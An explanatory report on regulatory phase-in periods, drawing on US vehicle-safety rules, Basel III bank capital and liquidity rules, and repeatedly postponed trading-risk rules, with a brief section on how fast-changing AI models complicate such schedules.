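# Regulatory phase-in periods and the safety of fast-moving AI systems

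## What a phase-in period is and why laws have them

A phase-in period is the time between a rule's adoption and the date it applies in full, whether in one step or several. Most large regulatory changes have one. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators gave banks years to build up capital. Vehicle makers in the US and Europe had years to meet tighter emission limits, and the EU's AI Act was also set to apply in stages. The practice assumes that the regulated product will still exist, in much the same form, when the duty begins. That's a fair assumption for a truck, but AI developers now replace their leading models within months.

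A US rule on rear-view cameras shows which dates a phase-in separates. Congress ordered the rule in the Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act of 2007 to prevent crashes in which a reversing vehicle hits someone the driver can't see. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety agency, wrote the rule. The dates below come from NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014).

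| Stage | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | April 7, 2014 | NHTSA published the final rule |
| Entry into force | June 6, 2014 | The text joined the federal regulations; carmakers did not yet have to fit anything |
| Date of application, first step | May 1, 2016 | Carmakers had to equip a share of their new vehicles |
| Date of application, in full | May 1, 2018 | Every new vehicle under 10,000 pounds needed a compliant system |
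| Start of fines | No separate date | A breach was punishable as soon as the duty bound |
| End of grandfathering | No legal date | Older cars stayed legal; NHTSA expected the whole fleet to have cameras by about 2054 |

The phase-in period here was a little over four years. Duties often begin later than a law's entry into force. The Office of the Federal Register's *Document Drafting Handbook* (2018), the manual for US agencies that publish rules, defines the effective date as the day the text of the federal regulations changes. The compliance date is the day people have to obey the rule. European lawyers make the same distinction between entry into force and application, and the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) calls the gap between them the transitional period. Counting from adoption gives a slightly longer period, which is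 more useful for studying behavior because firms can react as soon as they know the text.

Grandfathering means leaving products already on the market under the old rules, either temporarily or permanently. The Commission gives the example of a taximeter. A manufacturer sells the device to a distributor on January 10, new requirements apply from March 1, and a garage installs it in a taxi on March 20. The installation is legal because the device reached the market in January. Legislators can remove this protection for safety reasons, but they must do so expressly. A product can also lose its protection through substantial modification, a change so large that the law treats the result as a new product. Anyone who makes such a change in order to sell the result takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities.

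### The case for waiting

Firms need time to redesign what they sell. Under the US Clean Air Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a vehicle emission standard takes effect after whatever period the head of the Environmental Protection Agency finds necessary "to permit the development and application of the requisite technology", with consideration for cost. For heavy vehicles, Congress requires at least four years' notice and then at least three model years without another change, so that a manufacturer has some chance to earn back its investment.

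A weakness of this kind of test is that manufacturers know best how long a redesign takes, and they gain from a generous estimate. Congress seems to have seen the problem, since the same statute required the agency to commission a feasibility study from the National Academy of Sciences, with progress reports every six months.

The Commission also gives reasons other than redesign. National authorities and the independent bodies that inspect products need time to learn the new requirements. If they aren't ready, a manufacturer may be unable to get a good product certified, and the Commission warns of "blocking production". Sellers need time to clear stock made under the old rules. Committees need time to write the technical standards that turn a general requirement into something an engineer can test, although the Commission adds that EU product law can apply without such standards.

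A lack of test methods can be enough to delay a rule. In September 2025, NHTSA delayed updates to the government's car-safety ratings by one model year. A group representing nearly all major carmakers had complained that the agency had not published test procedures for pedestrian protection (Shepardson, 2025).

Trade law also encourages governments to give notice before new rules apply. According to the WTO TFA Database's *Measure 2.1*, governments in the World Trade Organization have agreed to publish new trade rules as early as possible before they enter into force. UNCTAD's *Getting Down to Business*, a United Nations guide to that agreement, argues that early publication helps traders plan and leaves less room for corruption. In the trade agreement between the EU and Canada, CETA's *Transparency* article requires each side to consider favorably a reasonable request for more time between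 a measure's adoption and its application. Both agreements exempt measures that would be ineffective if announced early or delayed. For example, importers could stockpile a product if a government announced an import ban a year ahead.

A phase-in period doesn't always need to last years. For federal rules on medical waste, the U.S. Code allows at most 90 days for a rule to take effect after it is issued, and the agency can shorten that period if firms don't need the full time.

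### The case against

The harm a law is meant to reduce continues during the phase-in period. NHTSA estimated that reversing crashes involving light vehicles killed 210 people a year, 31 percent of them children under five. At that rate, about 850 people died between the camera rule's publication and its full application. A faster phase-in would have saved only a few of them, because the rule covered only new vehicles and NHTSA expected cameras to prevent roughly 28 to 33 percent of such crashes.

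The agency's other figures give a fairer estimate of the harm from delay. It expected 27 percent of new vehicles to lack a camera in 2018 without the rule, and calculated that equipping them would eventually prevent 13 to 15 deaths a year. If sales are steady, equipping one model year of those vehicles would prevent about the same number of deaths over the vehicles' lifetimes. So each year of delay led to roughly 13 to 15 more deaths, spread over the decades the cars stayed on the road. The number was probably higher for the early years of delay, when fewer cars had cameras. This is small compared with 850, but it still matters, and the people affected had no say in the schedule.

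Economic theory also provides less support for phase-ins than their popularity suggests. *Setting the Initial Time-Profile of Climate Policy* (Williams, 2012) models a firm whose output depends on its emissions and on a stock of polluting equipment. The firm can't replace that stock all at once, because rapid investment costs more per unit than slow investment. If the regulator taxes emissions, the best tax at any moment equals the damage from one more unit of pollution, regardless of how long the policy has been in force: τ = ∂D/∂E, where τ is the tax, D the damage and E the rate of emissions.

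How quickly to tax and cut pollution depends on how the harm grows as pollution increases. If every unit of pollution does the same harm, the tax should start at its full level on day one. Emissions will still fall gradually, as firms invest less in polluting equipment and the old stock wears out. If each extra unit does more harm than the last, the tax should start above its long-run level and then come down. If pollution is nearly harmless up to a threshold and very harmful beyond it, emissions should drop to the threshold immediately.

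Williams does accept that adjustment costs justify tightening a limit on quantities gradually. Most product rules are closer to such a limit than to a tax, which a firm could pay and keep selling. A firm that can't yet meet a flat requirement has to stop selling, so the Commission's worry about blocked production is well founded here.

Williams partly accepts another argument for delay, that it is fairer to owners who bought equipment in good faith. In the extreme case where owners can neither sell nor clean up their equipment, announcing a tax for the near future stops new investment as quickly as imposing it today. Waiting then saves the owners money without adding pollution. In other cases waiting has a drawback, and Williams would rather compensate the owners directly.

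The other argument is that a regulator with few inspectors might start with the largest polluters and add the rest later, as the US did when it introduced trading in sulfur dioxide permits. Williams suspects it would often be better to cover everyone at once and send the inspectors to the largest plants first. The model is simple, with one product and one kind of equipment, and Williams doesn't claim it rules out other justifications.

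### Shapes of phase-in

The simplest phase-in schedule has a single compliance date. NHTSA (2024) used one in its rule on automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when the driver fails to. The rule entered into force on July 8, 2024, and nearly all new cars and light trucks must comply from September 1, 2029. This schedule is easy to understand, but it leaves the regulator with little to enforce for five years.

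Gradually raising the percentage of products that must comply spreads the work out. Carmakers had to put compliant cameras in 10 percent of their vehicles in the first year, 40 percent in the second, and all of them after that, according to Gardner Web's *U.S. Mandates Rearview Cameras*. The Clean Air Act used steps of 40, 80 and 100 percent of each manufacturer's sales for equipment that captures fuel vapor during refueling. Manufacturers choose which models to convert first and can wait for a redesign that was already planned. Early steps can be very easy to meet. NHTSA expected 73 percent of new vehicles to have some kind of camera by 2018 without the rule, so a 40 percent quota can't have been hard for many companies to meet, even though some existing cameras fell short of the new standard.

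Some laws set different dates for different firms or duties. Small-volume manufacturers have until September 2030 to meet the braking rule. The EU AI Act's dates vary by duty, and its bans take effect before most of its other requirements.

A law can also impose duties before the regulator can fine firms for ignoring them. The EU began this way with its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. A firm that ignores its duties during this period still breaks the law, but whether the duties change its behavior depends on how much it cares about its reputation, its customers and what the regulator will remember later.

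### Four responses to a distant deadline

Suppose a government adopts a noise limit for lawn mowers in 2026 but does not apply it until 2030. Firms can respond in four ways, and one firm may well combine several.

- Early compliance is meeting the requirement before it binds: a manufacturer sells only quiet mowers from 2027.
- Pre-buying is making, selling or buying more of the old product to avoid the new rule: a gardening company buys a decade's supply of loud mowers in 2029.
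- Gaming is meeting the measured requirement without delivering what the measure stands for: an engineer designs a mower that is quiet at the speed used in the test and loud in thick grass.
- Lobbying for postponement is asking for a formal change that moves the date of application later: a trade association tells the ministry that laboratories aren't ready and asks for 2032.

People use "front-loading" for both early compliance and pre-buying because both move activity ahead of the deadline, but their effects are opposite. Early compliance brings quiet mowers into use sooner, while pre-buying adds loud ones that will run for years after 2030. A rise in sales just before a deadline can therefore be good or bad, depending on which product people are buying.

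Lawmakers have long known that companies can use the time before a standard takes effect to avoid it. The Clean Air Act ties its standards to model years, so a manufacturer could in principle avoid a new standard by building next year's cars early and labeling them as this year's. Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency the power to redefine "model year" to prevent this.

It is hard to show that a future deadline made firms comply early, because they may have been heading that way regardless. When the camera rule came out, the U.S. Department of Transportation said companies were already installing many cameras because of consumer demand, but NHTSA was less sure. Carmakers had known since the 2007 Act what was coming, and the agency admitted that it couldn't separate the effect of market demand from the effect of anticipating the rule. It thought the market explanation more likely,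 but it also calculated the benefits assuming that market forces alone would have put cameras in only 59 percent of new vehicles by 2018. On that assumption, the benefits attributable to the Act and the rule rose from $265–396 million a year to $398–595 million.

The braking rule shows how uncertain a deadline five years away can be. In November 2024 NHTSA amended the rule but kept its deadlines (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). Two months later the carmakers' association sued to overturn it, calling it "practically impossible with available technology", and the new administration delayed the amended rule's entry into force for a review, Carrier Management (2025) reported. By April 2026 carmakers were "in limbo" over whether, when and in what form the rule would apply, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris,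 Cheatum and Brown, 2026). A carmaker that had not begun its redesign in 2024 had so far lost nothing, and had avoided spending money on a requirement that might never take effect.

### AI models and AI systems

With AI it is less obvious what "the product" is. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. A developer trains the model by having a computer adjust these numbers repeatedly until they turn an input, such as a question in English, into a useful output. An AI system is what a company builds around a model so that people can use it. It includes the screen the user sees, the standing instructions the model receives, the documents it can search, the actions it can take and the filters on its answers.

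Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies do it. Most others pay a developer for access over the internet, or download a model that its developer has released. The same model can therefore power a recruiter's tool for sorting job applications, a bank's customer chat and a programmer's assistant. If the developer replaces the model, all three can start to behave differently, even if the companies that offer them have changed nothing else.

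A legislator can put a duty on the developer of a model, on the company that sells a recruiting tool built on it, or on both, and can give each a different date. Grandfathering is also harder to apply to such a tool than to a taximeter, which stays the same after it is sold. A recruiting tool sold in January may be running on a different model by March, and someone has to decide whether that counts as a substantial modification.

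## Bank capital after 2010: banks that complied years early

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators gave banks more than eight years to build up more capital to absorb losses. The largest banks finished about four years early, even though the schedule required very little at first.

### What bank capital does

A bank's capital is mostly money that its shareholders have put into the business or left there. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Australian Bank Capital and the Regulatory Framework* (2010) describes capital, in its simplest form, as the bank's ability to withstand losses without becoming insolvent. Regulators compare capital with the bank's assets and give riskier assets more weight. The following example uses an imaginary small bank and simplified weights.

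| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | €10 million | 0% | €0 |
| Mortgages | €40 million | 50% | €20 million |
| Business loans | €50 million | 100% | €50 million |
| Total | €100 million | | €70 million |

Suppose depositors and other lenders supplied €98.6 million of this and shareholders supplied €1.4 million. The common equity ratio is 1.4 divided by 70, or 2 percent, which was the international minimum before the reform. If business borrowers fail to repay €2 million, the shareholders' money is gone and the bank can't repay everyone it owes. If the shareholders had supplied €4.9 million, a ratio of 7 percent, the same loss would leave €2.9 million of their money and the bank could keep operating.

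The bank can get from 2 to 7 percent by raising another €3.5 million, either from its profits or by selling shares. It can also reach 7 percent without new capital by swapping every business loan for government bonds, which cuts its risk-weighted assets to €20 million but leaves local firms without credit. Regulators feared that banks in a hurry would do something like this.

### The 2010 schedule

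The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes international standards for banks, which its members then have to turn into national law. Its *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010) set out the following steps for the new package, called Basel III, each applying from January 1.

| Year | Minimum common equity | Added buffer | Total | Share of new deductions that counted |
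|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.5% | – | 3.5% | – |
| 2014 | 4% | – | 4% | 20% |
| 2015 | 4.5% | – | 4.5% | 40% |
| 2016 | 4.5% | 0.625% | 5.125% | 60% |
| 2017 | 4.5% | 1.25% | 5.75% | 80% |
| 2018 | 4.5% | 1.875% | 6.375% | 100% |
| 2019 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7% | 100% |

A bank may use the buffer in bad times, but the closer its capital falls to the minimum, the less it may pay out in dividends and bonuses. The world's most important banks later received a surcharge of 1 to 3.5 percentage points on top of the 7 percent, also due in full by 2019.

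The deductions in the last column made a large difference. They remove items that accountants count as equity but that are of little use when a bank is losing money, such as goodwill, the premium a company pays when it buys another business. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, reported the effect of the new definitions on 74 large banks in *Financial regulatory reform*, a chapter of its 2011 annual report. At the end of 2009, their average ratio was 11.1 percent before the deductions and the new risk weights, and 5.7 percent after them.

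The Committee also prevented one kind of pre-buying. Banks could keep counting some types of capital that had failed to absorb losses in the crisis, in amounts that shrank over ten years, but only if they had issued it before the announcement of September 12, 2010. A bank therefore couldn't use the phase-in period to build up the old, cheaper kind.

### The argument over speed

In 2009, before regulators had agreed on any numbers, the Basel Committee said in its *Comprehensive response to the global banking crisis* that the phase-in would not impede the economic recovery. Third World Resurgence reported that in July 2010 Germany was the only one of the 27 member countries to withhold its agreement until the Committee had settled the levels and the timing. Germany signed in September. Analysts at the time thought that most US banks already complied and that some European banks would have to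 raise capital.

The Financial Stability Board (2010), which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, argued that giving banks time would almost certainly soften any effect on lending. It and the Committee had asked a team of economic modelers, the Macroeconomic Assessment Group, to estimate how much the new requirements would reduce GDP. The group's *Assessing the macroeconomic impact of the transition to stronger capital and liquidity* (2010) estimated a reduction of no more than about 0.19 percent for each percentage point of extra capital, if banks had four years to build it. The reduction would be largest four and a half years after the transition began.

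The group's final report examined the schedule that regulators had by then agreed on. Large banks needed to raise their capital ratios from about 5.7 to 7 percent. If they had eight years to do so, the middle estimate was that the loss would peak at 0.22 percent of GDP, almost nine years after the start. Estimates varied considerably across models, with most between 0.1 and nearly 0.5 percent.

Scaling the four-year estimate to 1.3 points gives a low point of about 0.25 percent. Doubling the length of the phase-in therefore saved roughly 0.03 percent of GDP at the low point, which is much less than the spread among the models' estimates. The slower schedule mainly spread the cost over more years. Annual growth would be 0.03 points lower for almost nine years, compared with 0.05 points lower for four and a half.

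These figures leave out the added risk of a banking crisis during the wait. A separate Committee group found that a country has a banking crisis once every 20 to 25 years on average, and that the median crisis costs 60 percent of a year's GDP in total. If thin capital raises the chance of a crisis in a given year by one percentage point, the expected loss is 0.6 percent of GDP. Nobody knew how much four extra years of thin capital would raise that chance, but an increase of a small fraction of a percentage point could have outweighed the saving from a slower phase-in.

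The BIS wanted many banks to move faster than the schedule. It described the dates as deadlines and urged countries with profitable banks to act sooner if the banks could do so without restricting credit. It also warned supervisors not to let banks raise their payouts just because the deadline was distant. By late 2012, some people were asking whether Basel III could wait until the economy was stronger. In *Basel III*, the Committee's secretary general called the approach "hasten slowly" and said the 2013 requirements were "not onerous" (Byres, 2012).

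### The shortfall closes

The Basel Committee collected data from banks twice a year and calculated how much more capital they would need if the full 2019 rules already applied. It published the first results in April 2012 (Basel Committee, 2012). The table also includes results published in September 2012, March 2013, September 2014 and March 2015, and a later release of data for the end of 2014. It covers large, internationally active banks, about 100 of which took part each time.

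| Date of the data | Common equity missing against the full 2019 target | Average ratio under the full rules | Minimum in force under the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | €485.6 billion | 7.1% | 2% (old definition) |
| December 2011 | €374.1 billion | 7.7% | 2% (old definition) |
| June 2012 | €208.2 billion | 8.5% | 2% (old definition) |
| December 2013 | €15.1 billion | 10.2% | 3.5% |
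| June 2014 | €3.9 billion | 10.8% | 4% |
| December 2014 | None | 11.1% | 4% |

The target here is 7 percent plus the surcharge for the most important banks. The Committee added up the shortfalls of banks below the target without subtracting other banks' surpluses, so the total shortfall was large in 2011 even though the average bank was above 7 percent. By June 2014 every large bank had passed 7 percent, and the remaining €3.9 billion was capital that a few of the very largest still needed to meet the surcharge.

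That last figure covers only common equity. Banks must also hold some lower-quality capital, such as long-term debt that takes losses when a bank fails. With those requirements included, the large banks were still €101.2 billion short in June 2014, according to the Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2015). They closed the gap first in common equity, which regulators and investors cared about most.

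The sample and the exchange rates changed between dates, so the exact size of each fall is uncertain. The March 2013 release also appears to contain an error, because it gives a fall of €175.9 billion over six months while the published totals differ by €165.9 billion. The overall trend still holds, since large banks that reported at every date held 44.9 percent more common equity in June 2014 than at the end of 2010.

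The €485.6 billion shortfall was also smaller than it sounds. It equaled about 16 months of the same banks' combined profits, although banks without a shortfall earned some of those profits.

In *Banks and capital requirements*, Cohen and Scatigna (2014) studied how 94 large banks from rich and emerging economies raised their capital ratios. Most of the increase came from profits the banks kept, and a smaller part from lower risk weights. On average the banks kept expanding their lending, though more slowly in Europe, so the mass retreat from lending that regulators had feared didn't happen. Shareholders and borrowers paid for much of the new capital through lower dividends and, in the rich economies, wider margins on loans.

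### Why banks didn't wait

One explanation is that investors judged banks by the final standard. Almost every bank could pass a 3.5 percent test, so investors could learn very little about a bank's safety from that test and more from whether it already met 7 percent. Byres said that investors and rating agencies had come to value a strong capital base, and that weak banks would pay much more to borrow. Before 2007, markets had rewarded banks for holding as little capital as possible.

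Byres had a professional interest in saying that the reform suited the banks, but later data partly support the claim. The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) found that the price of insurance against a bank's default fell more for banks that had lower ratios when their regulators proposed the new rules. Over the next five years, the price fell by an extra 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point lower the bank's ratio had been. The result is based on 46 banks, and another market-based measure of default risk showed no such effect. The result also doesn't prove that the banks built capital to get cheaper funding.

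The Committee's monitoring probably helped only indirectly, because banks submitted their data voluntarily and in confidence, and the Committee published only totals, averages and ranges. An investor could learn that the average large bank stood at 8.5 percent in mid-2012, but had to find out from a particular bank, or from an analyst, whether that bank was ahead or behind.

The leverage ratio, a simpler requirement that compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights, offers a partial test of whether publishing a bank's progress speeds up its compliance. Regulators expected banks to publish their leverage ratios from 2015, three years before the 3 percent minimum became binding. Average ratios rose strongly, but the Basel Committee found that banks that started with weak ratios did not gain on the others. Most already met the minimum, so they had less need to catch up, but the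 finding still gives some reason to doubt that published progress reports would speed up compliance with AI law.

Supervisors also pushed banks to raise capital. The Basel Committee told banks with capital ratios between the minimum and 7 percent to hold on to their earnings until they had filled the buffer. In the US, a 2010 law required banks with more than $50 billion in assets to undergo annual stress tests, in which a bank has to show that it would survive a severe recession. These measures can't explain the whole increase, because smaller US banks that faced neither the tests nor the surcharge also raised their ratios to well above the new minimum, according to the Cleveland Fed's *The Evolution of US Bank Capital around the Implementation of Basel III* (2024).

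It is also unclear from the US data how much of the increase Basel III caused. Average ratios there had begun to rise by early 2009, well before the international agreement. They rose by up to 6 percentage points after the crisis and leveled off around 2012, and US regulators published their proposal only in June of that year. Banks that had just come through a financial crisis had their own good reasons to want more capital. Still, the Cleveland Fed cites 2022 research by Fritsch and Siedlarek that isolates a response to the rule. They compared banks by how much the new definitions would reduce their measured capital, and found that the hardest-hit banks reacted most strongly soon after the proposal came out.

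### Measuring the effect of the rule

The Committee's 2022 evaluation applied a similar idea internationally. It drew on data from 377 banks in 26 countries and territories, mostly for 2011 to 2019, and estimated an equation of this form:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + θₜ + γ·Mₜ₋₁ + Σₖ βₖ·Dₖ·Impactᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here y is the capital ratio of bank i at time t. α captures lasting differences between banks, θ captures whatever affected all banks at the same time, M stands for economic conditions such as growth and interest rates, and ε is the error. D marks the number of years, k, since the bank's own regulator proposed the new rules. Impact is the negative of the bank's capital ratio on the proposal date, so weaker banks have higher values. The coefficient β gives the extra improvement of a bank that started one point lower.

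β was 0.08 after one year and 0.18 after five. If one bank started at 6 percent and another at 7, the gap between them would shrink to about 0.82 points in five years. That effect is modest next to the rise in the average ratio, from about 7 percent in 2011 to about 13 percent in 2021. The method can't show how much of that rise was due to Basel III, because θ removes anything that moved all banks together, including any effect the reform had on all of them.

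Even the 0.18 may not be entirely due to the rule. Banks with little capital after a crisis tend to rebuild it whether or not a regulator asks, and good economic conditions throughout the period made it easy to retain profits. Some banks may also have acted before their own regulator published a proposal. The Committee was assessing its own work, and it concedes that weak and strong banks may differ in ways the equation doesn't capture.

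A comparison within Japan avoids some of these problems. Basel III applied to Japanese banks that operate internationally but not to purely domestic ones. The Basel Committee found that the international banks improved their ratios more. Both groups had the same economy and central bank, so this is better evidence that the rule had an effect, though international banks also face more scrutiny from foreign investors.

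In its evaluation, the Committee also broke down the growth in the weaker banks' capital ratios and called new capital the main driver. But by its own coefficients, new capital accounted for about 62 percent of the catch-up and slower growth in average risk weights for about 49 percent, while faster growth in total assets offset about 11 percent. Lower risk weights can mean that a bank has moved into safer assets, or that it has gamed the rules by measuring the same assets more favorably. The Committee adds that this part of the result depends on which banks are included.

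### Where the phase-in worked less well

Basel III also contained a liquidity rule, and banks won both a softer version of it and more time to comply. The rule, called the liquidity coverage ratio, requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover the money that would flow out during 30 days of severe stress. The 2010 schedule introduced it on January 1, 2015. In January 2013 the Committee lowered the 2015 requirement to 60 percent of the full amount, rising 10 percentage points a year to 100 percent in 2019. It also let banks count some mortgage-backed securities toward the requirement.

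An article from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) said the Committee had given in to pressure from the world's banks, which had argued that the original list of acceptable assets was too narrow and that the rule would damage the recovery. The ICC was itself asking for easier treatment of trade finance at the time, so it did not oppose lighter rules.

In June 2011 the banks in the Committee's sample were €1.76 trillion short of the full liquidity requirement, more than three times the large banks' shortfall in common equity. That may be part of why regulators moved the liquidity deadline but not the capital deadline.

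Many banks still complied early. In June 2014, before even the 60 percent step applied, 80 percent of the banks in the Basel Committee's sample already met the full 2019 requirement. It is hard to tell how much they had improved, because the Committee had loosened the definition in the meantime. The large banks' average rose from 91 percent at the end of 2011 to 121 percent in mid-2014, but the first figure is based on the strict rule and the second on the looser one.

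A second liquidity rule requires stable funding over a year. It was due in 2018, but most countries did not apply it until after 2019. The evidence is mixed on whether weak banks caught up with strong ones on this measure. The summary of the 2022 evaluation reports that they did, but the evaluation's main regression shows no such effect, though it shows a clear one for the 30-day rule. Banks may have hurried less because the standard was not final until October 2014, but the Committee also had less data on it.

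Another limitation of the monitoring figures is that most of them describe a bank on only two days of the year, June 30 and December 31. A bank that knows the date can improve some ratios for that day alone, for example by letting short-term loans to other financial firms run out just before it and making new ones just after. This practice, called window dressing, is a form of gaming because it makes the bank safer only on the day of the report.

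Window dressing is easiest with ratios that depend on the size of the balance sheet, such as the leverage ratio. It can't account for most of the rise in capital, because profits that a bank has retained for three years don't disappear after the reporting date. Half-yearly data can't show how much banks window-dressed the other ratios.

The Committee left several difficult parts of Basel III for later and finished many of them only in December 2017 or afterwards. Regulators have repeatedly postponed one of these parts, the new rules for the risks banks take when they trade.

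## Bank trading-risk rules: a deadline repeatedly postponed

Large banks trade bonds, shares and derivatives, and a sudden move in prices can cost them billions. The 2008 crisis showed that the capital rules for this business were weak. The Basel Committee fixed the most urgent problems in 2009, then began a deeper rewrite, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, and published the result as *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016). The new rules were due to start in 2019, but by early December 2026 the EU, the UK and the US had still not put them into effect.

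### What the rules change

A bank's trading book holds the assets it means to sell or hedge soon, while loans it plans to keep go in the banking book. Under the older rules, a bank could use its own model to calculate its value at risk, the ten-day loss it should exceed only 1 percent of the time. That figure doesn't measure how large the losses are in the worst 1 percent of cases. Two portfolios can have the same value at risk of €10 million even if one would lose €12 million in a disaster and the other €200 million. The new rules use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of cases, which is higher for the second portfolio.

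The older rules also assumed that a bank could exit any position within 10 days. The new ones set longer periods for assets that are harder to sell (Regulation Tomorrow, 2016). If price moves on different days are independent, the possible loss grows with the square root of the holding period, so going from 10 days to 40 doubles it. The review also draws a firmer line between the two books, because a bank that can choose where to record an asset will tend to choose the book that requires less capital.

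The output floor belongs to a wider package that the Basel Committee finished in December 2017. Large banks can ask supervisors for permission to measure risk with their own models instead of a standard formula, and the models often give a lower answer. The floor limits the saving:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (own models' result) and (72.5% × standard formula's result)

Suppose a bank's models put its risk-weighted assets at €60 billion and the formula puts them at €100 billion. With the floor at its final level of 72.5 percent, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. At a 7 percent ratio, it then needs about €5.1 billion of common equity instead of €4.2 billion. The Committee planned to start the floor at 50 percent and raise it to the final level over five years.

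### The start dates

The table lists the dates that regulators set or proposed for the trading rules and the rest of the 2017 package.

| Decision | Where | What it covered | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | International | Trading rules | January 1, 2019 |
| December 2017 | International | Whole package, including trading rules | January 1, 2022 |
| March 2020 | International | Whole package | January 1, 2023 |
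| 2024 | EU | Everything except trading rules | January 1, 2025 |
| 2024 | EU | Trading rules | January 1, 2026 |
| June 2025 | EU | Trading rules | January 1, 2027 |
| June 2026 | EU | Any extra capital the trading rules require | January 1, 2030 |
| 2022 to 2024 | UK | Whole package | January 1, 2025, then July 1, 2025, then January 1, 2026 |
| January 2025 | UK | Whole package | January 1, 2027 |
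| July 2025 | UK | Banks' own models for trading risk | January 1, 2028 |
| July 2023 | US | Whole package | July 1, 2025, in full by July 2028 |
| March 2026 | US | Whole package | None proposed |

By December 2026 only one of these dates had arrived and held, the EU's start in January 2025 for everything except trading.

In March 2020, central bank governors and supervisors delayed Basel III by a year so that banks could concentrate on the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision announce deferral of Basel III implementation* (2020). They also moved the last step of the output floor from 2027 to 2028, Regulation Tomorrow (2020) reported. The UK government and its bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, promised a timetable "consistent with the one year delay" (*Statement from HM Treasury and the Prudential Regulation Authority*). Since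 the international date moved for everyone, no country's banks gained an advantage. Individual governments and regulators chose the later delays.

The EU's measure of June 2026 is unusual because it keeps the date of application and removes most of its effect. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* describes a multiplier that will apply for three years from January 1, 2027. A bank calculates its requirement under the new rules and then scales it back to the old level:

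multiplier = old requirement ÷ new requirement

If the old rules require €1 billion of capital and the new ones €1.25 billion, the multiplier is 0.8 and the bank still needs only €1 billion. The multiplier is for banks that would otherwise need more capital, so if other banks' requirements fall under the new rules, the total across all banks will be lower than under the old rules until 2030.

The measure also relaxes two tests of a bank's own model, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). One checks whether the model explains a trading desk's profits and losses, and the other checks whether the risks the model tracks are supported by enough real prices. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had three months to object, which could be extended to six.

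This is still better than another plain postponement, because banks have to build the new calculations and supervisors can learn how much capital the rules would require. But a bank that was undercapitalized for its trading in 2026 can stay that way for three more years.

### The US "endgame"

US regulators call the 2017 package the Basel III endgame. In July 2023 they first proposed adopting it, for all banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The proposal went beyond the international standard in several places. It failed because Congress, the banks and some governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, opposed it (Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026)). Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, outlined a softer version in a speech in September 2024. His successor, Michelle Bowman, led a third attempt, and in March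 2026 the agencies withdrew the 2023 proposals and published new ones.

The estimated effect on capital shrank each time. The 2023 and 2024 figures below come from EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), except the 19 percent, which comes from Banking Dive. The 2026 figures come from *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, by Fed staff (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026).

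| Version | Banks | Change in required common equity |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | All affected bank holding companies | +16% |
| July 2023 | The biggest banks | +19% |
| September 2024 | The most important banks | +9% |
| March 2026, Basel III rule alone | The nine largest and most international banks | +1.4% |
| March 2026, with a lower surcharge for the most important banks | Same nine | −2.4% |
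| March 2026, with the lower surcharge and easier stress tests | Same nine | −4.8% |

The 16 percent figure from 2023 is most comparable to the 1.4 percent figure from 2026, although the 2023 figure covers more banks. The 4.8 percent cut better indicates how much capital the nine banks would need if regulators adopted everything proposed.

The 2026 proposal also drops the output floor for trading risk. It turns the standard formula into a cap, according to *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (Barr, 2026). If the formula gave €100 billion for a bank's trading risk and the bank's own models gave €60 billion, the bank would use €60 billion. If the models gave €120 billion, it would use €100 billion. But for credit risk, the proposal bans banks' own models. Bowman called this ban the largest departure from the international standard and said it makes US requirements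 higher than those abroad.

The agencies' March 2026 proposal included no effective date and asked the public about timing, according to Debevoise (2026). On December 1, Bowman told Congress that the Fed expected to finish the rule soon. The rule was still not final on December 6, but the Fed's board had scheduled a vote for December 10 (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

### How one delay leads to another

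Competitive postponement happens when a government delays a rule because its rivals have delayed theirs, which gives those rivals a reason to keep waiting. Suppose a bank in Paris and a bank in New York both want to trade bonds with the same pension fund. If only the Paris bank has to hold extra capital, it must charge more or earn less, so the European Commission waits for the US to act. A US bank can then tell its regulators that Europe isn't applying the rule either.

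The European Commission's *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year* (2025) gives "further delays" in other major jurisdictions as the reason for moving the EU date to 2027. The Commission had given much the same reason for the move to 2026. A year after the 2025 proposal, it justified the multiplier by saying that other jurisdictions would probably be at least another year late. Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame, Take Two* (2026) describes the EU and UK delays as responses to the position in the US.

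The evidence that the US was waiting for Europe is much weaker. The 2023 US proposal failed mainly because of opposition at home. At the Fed's meeting in March 2026, a staff member said other jurisdictions were still completing their own versions, but only as a reason to compare approaches with them. So other governments were mostly copying a delay in the US, the largest market, rather than all waiting for each other.

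Competitive pressure can also change what a rule requires. Barr warned that other countries would drop the output floor for trading if the US did, and a Mondaq article raised the same possibility. In the 2025 press release announcing the delay to 2027, the EU's commissioner for financial services, Maria Luís Albuquerque, said that "the EU shall not participate in a race-to-the-bottom".

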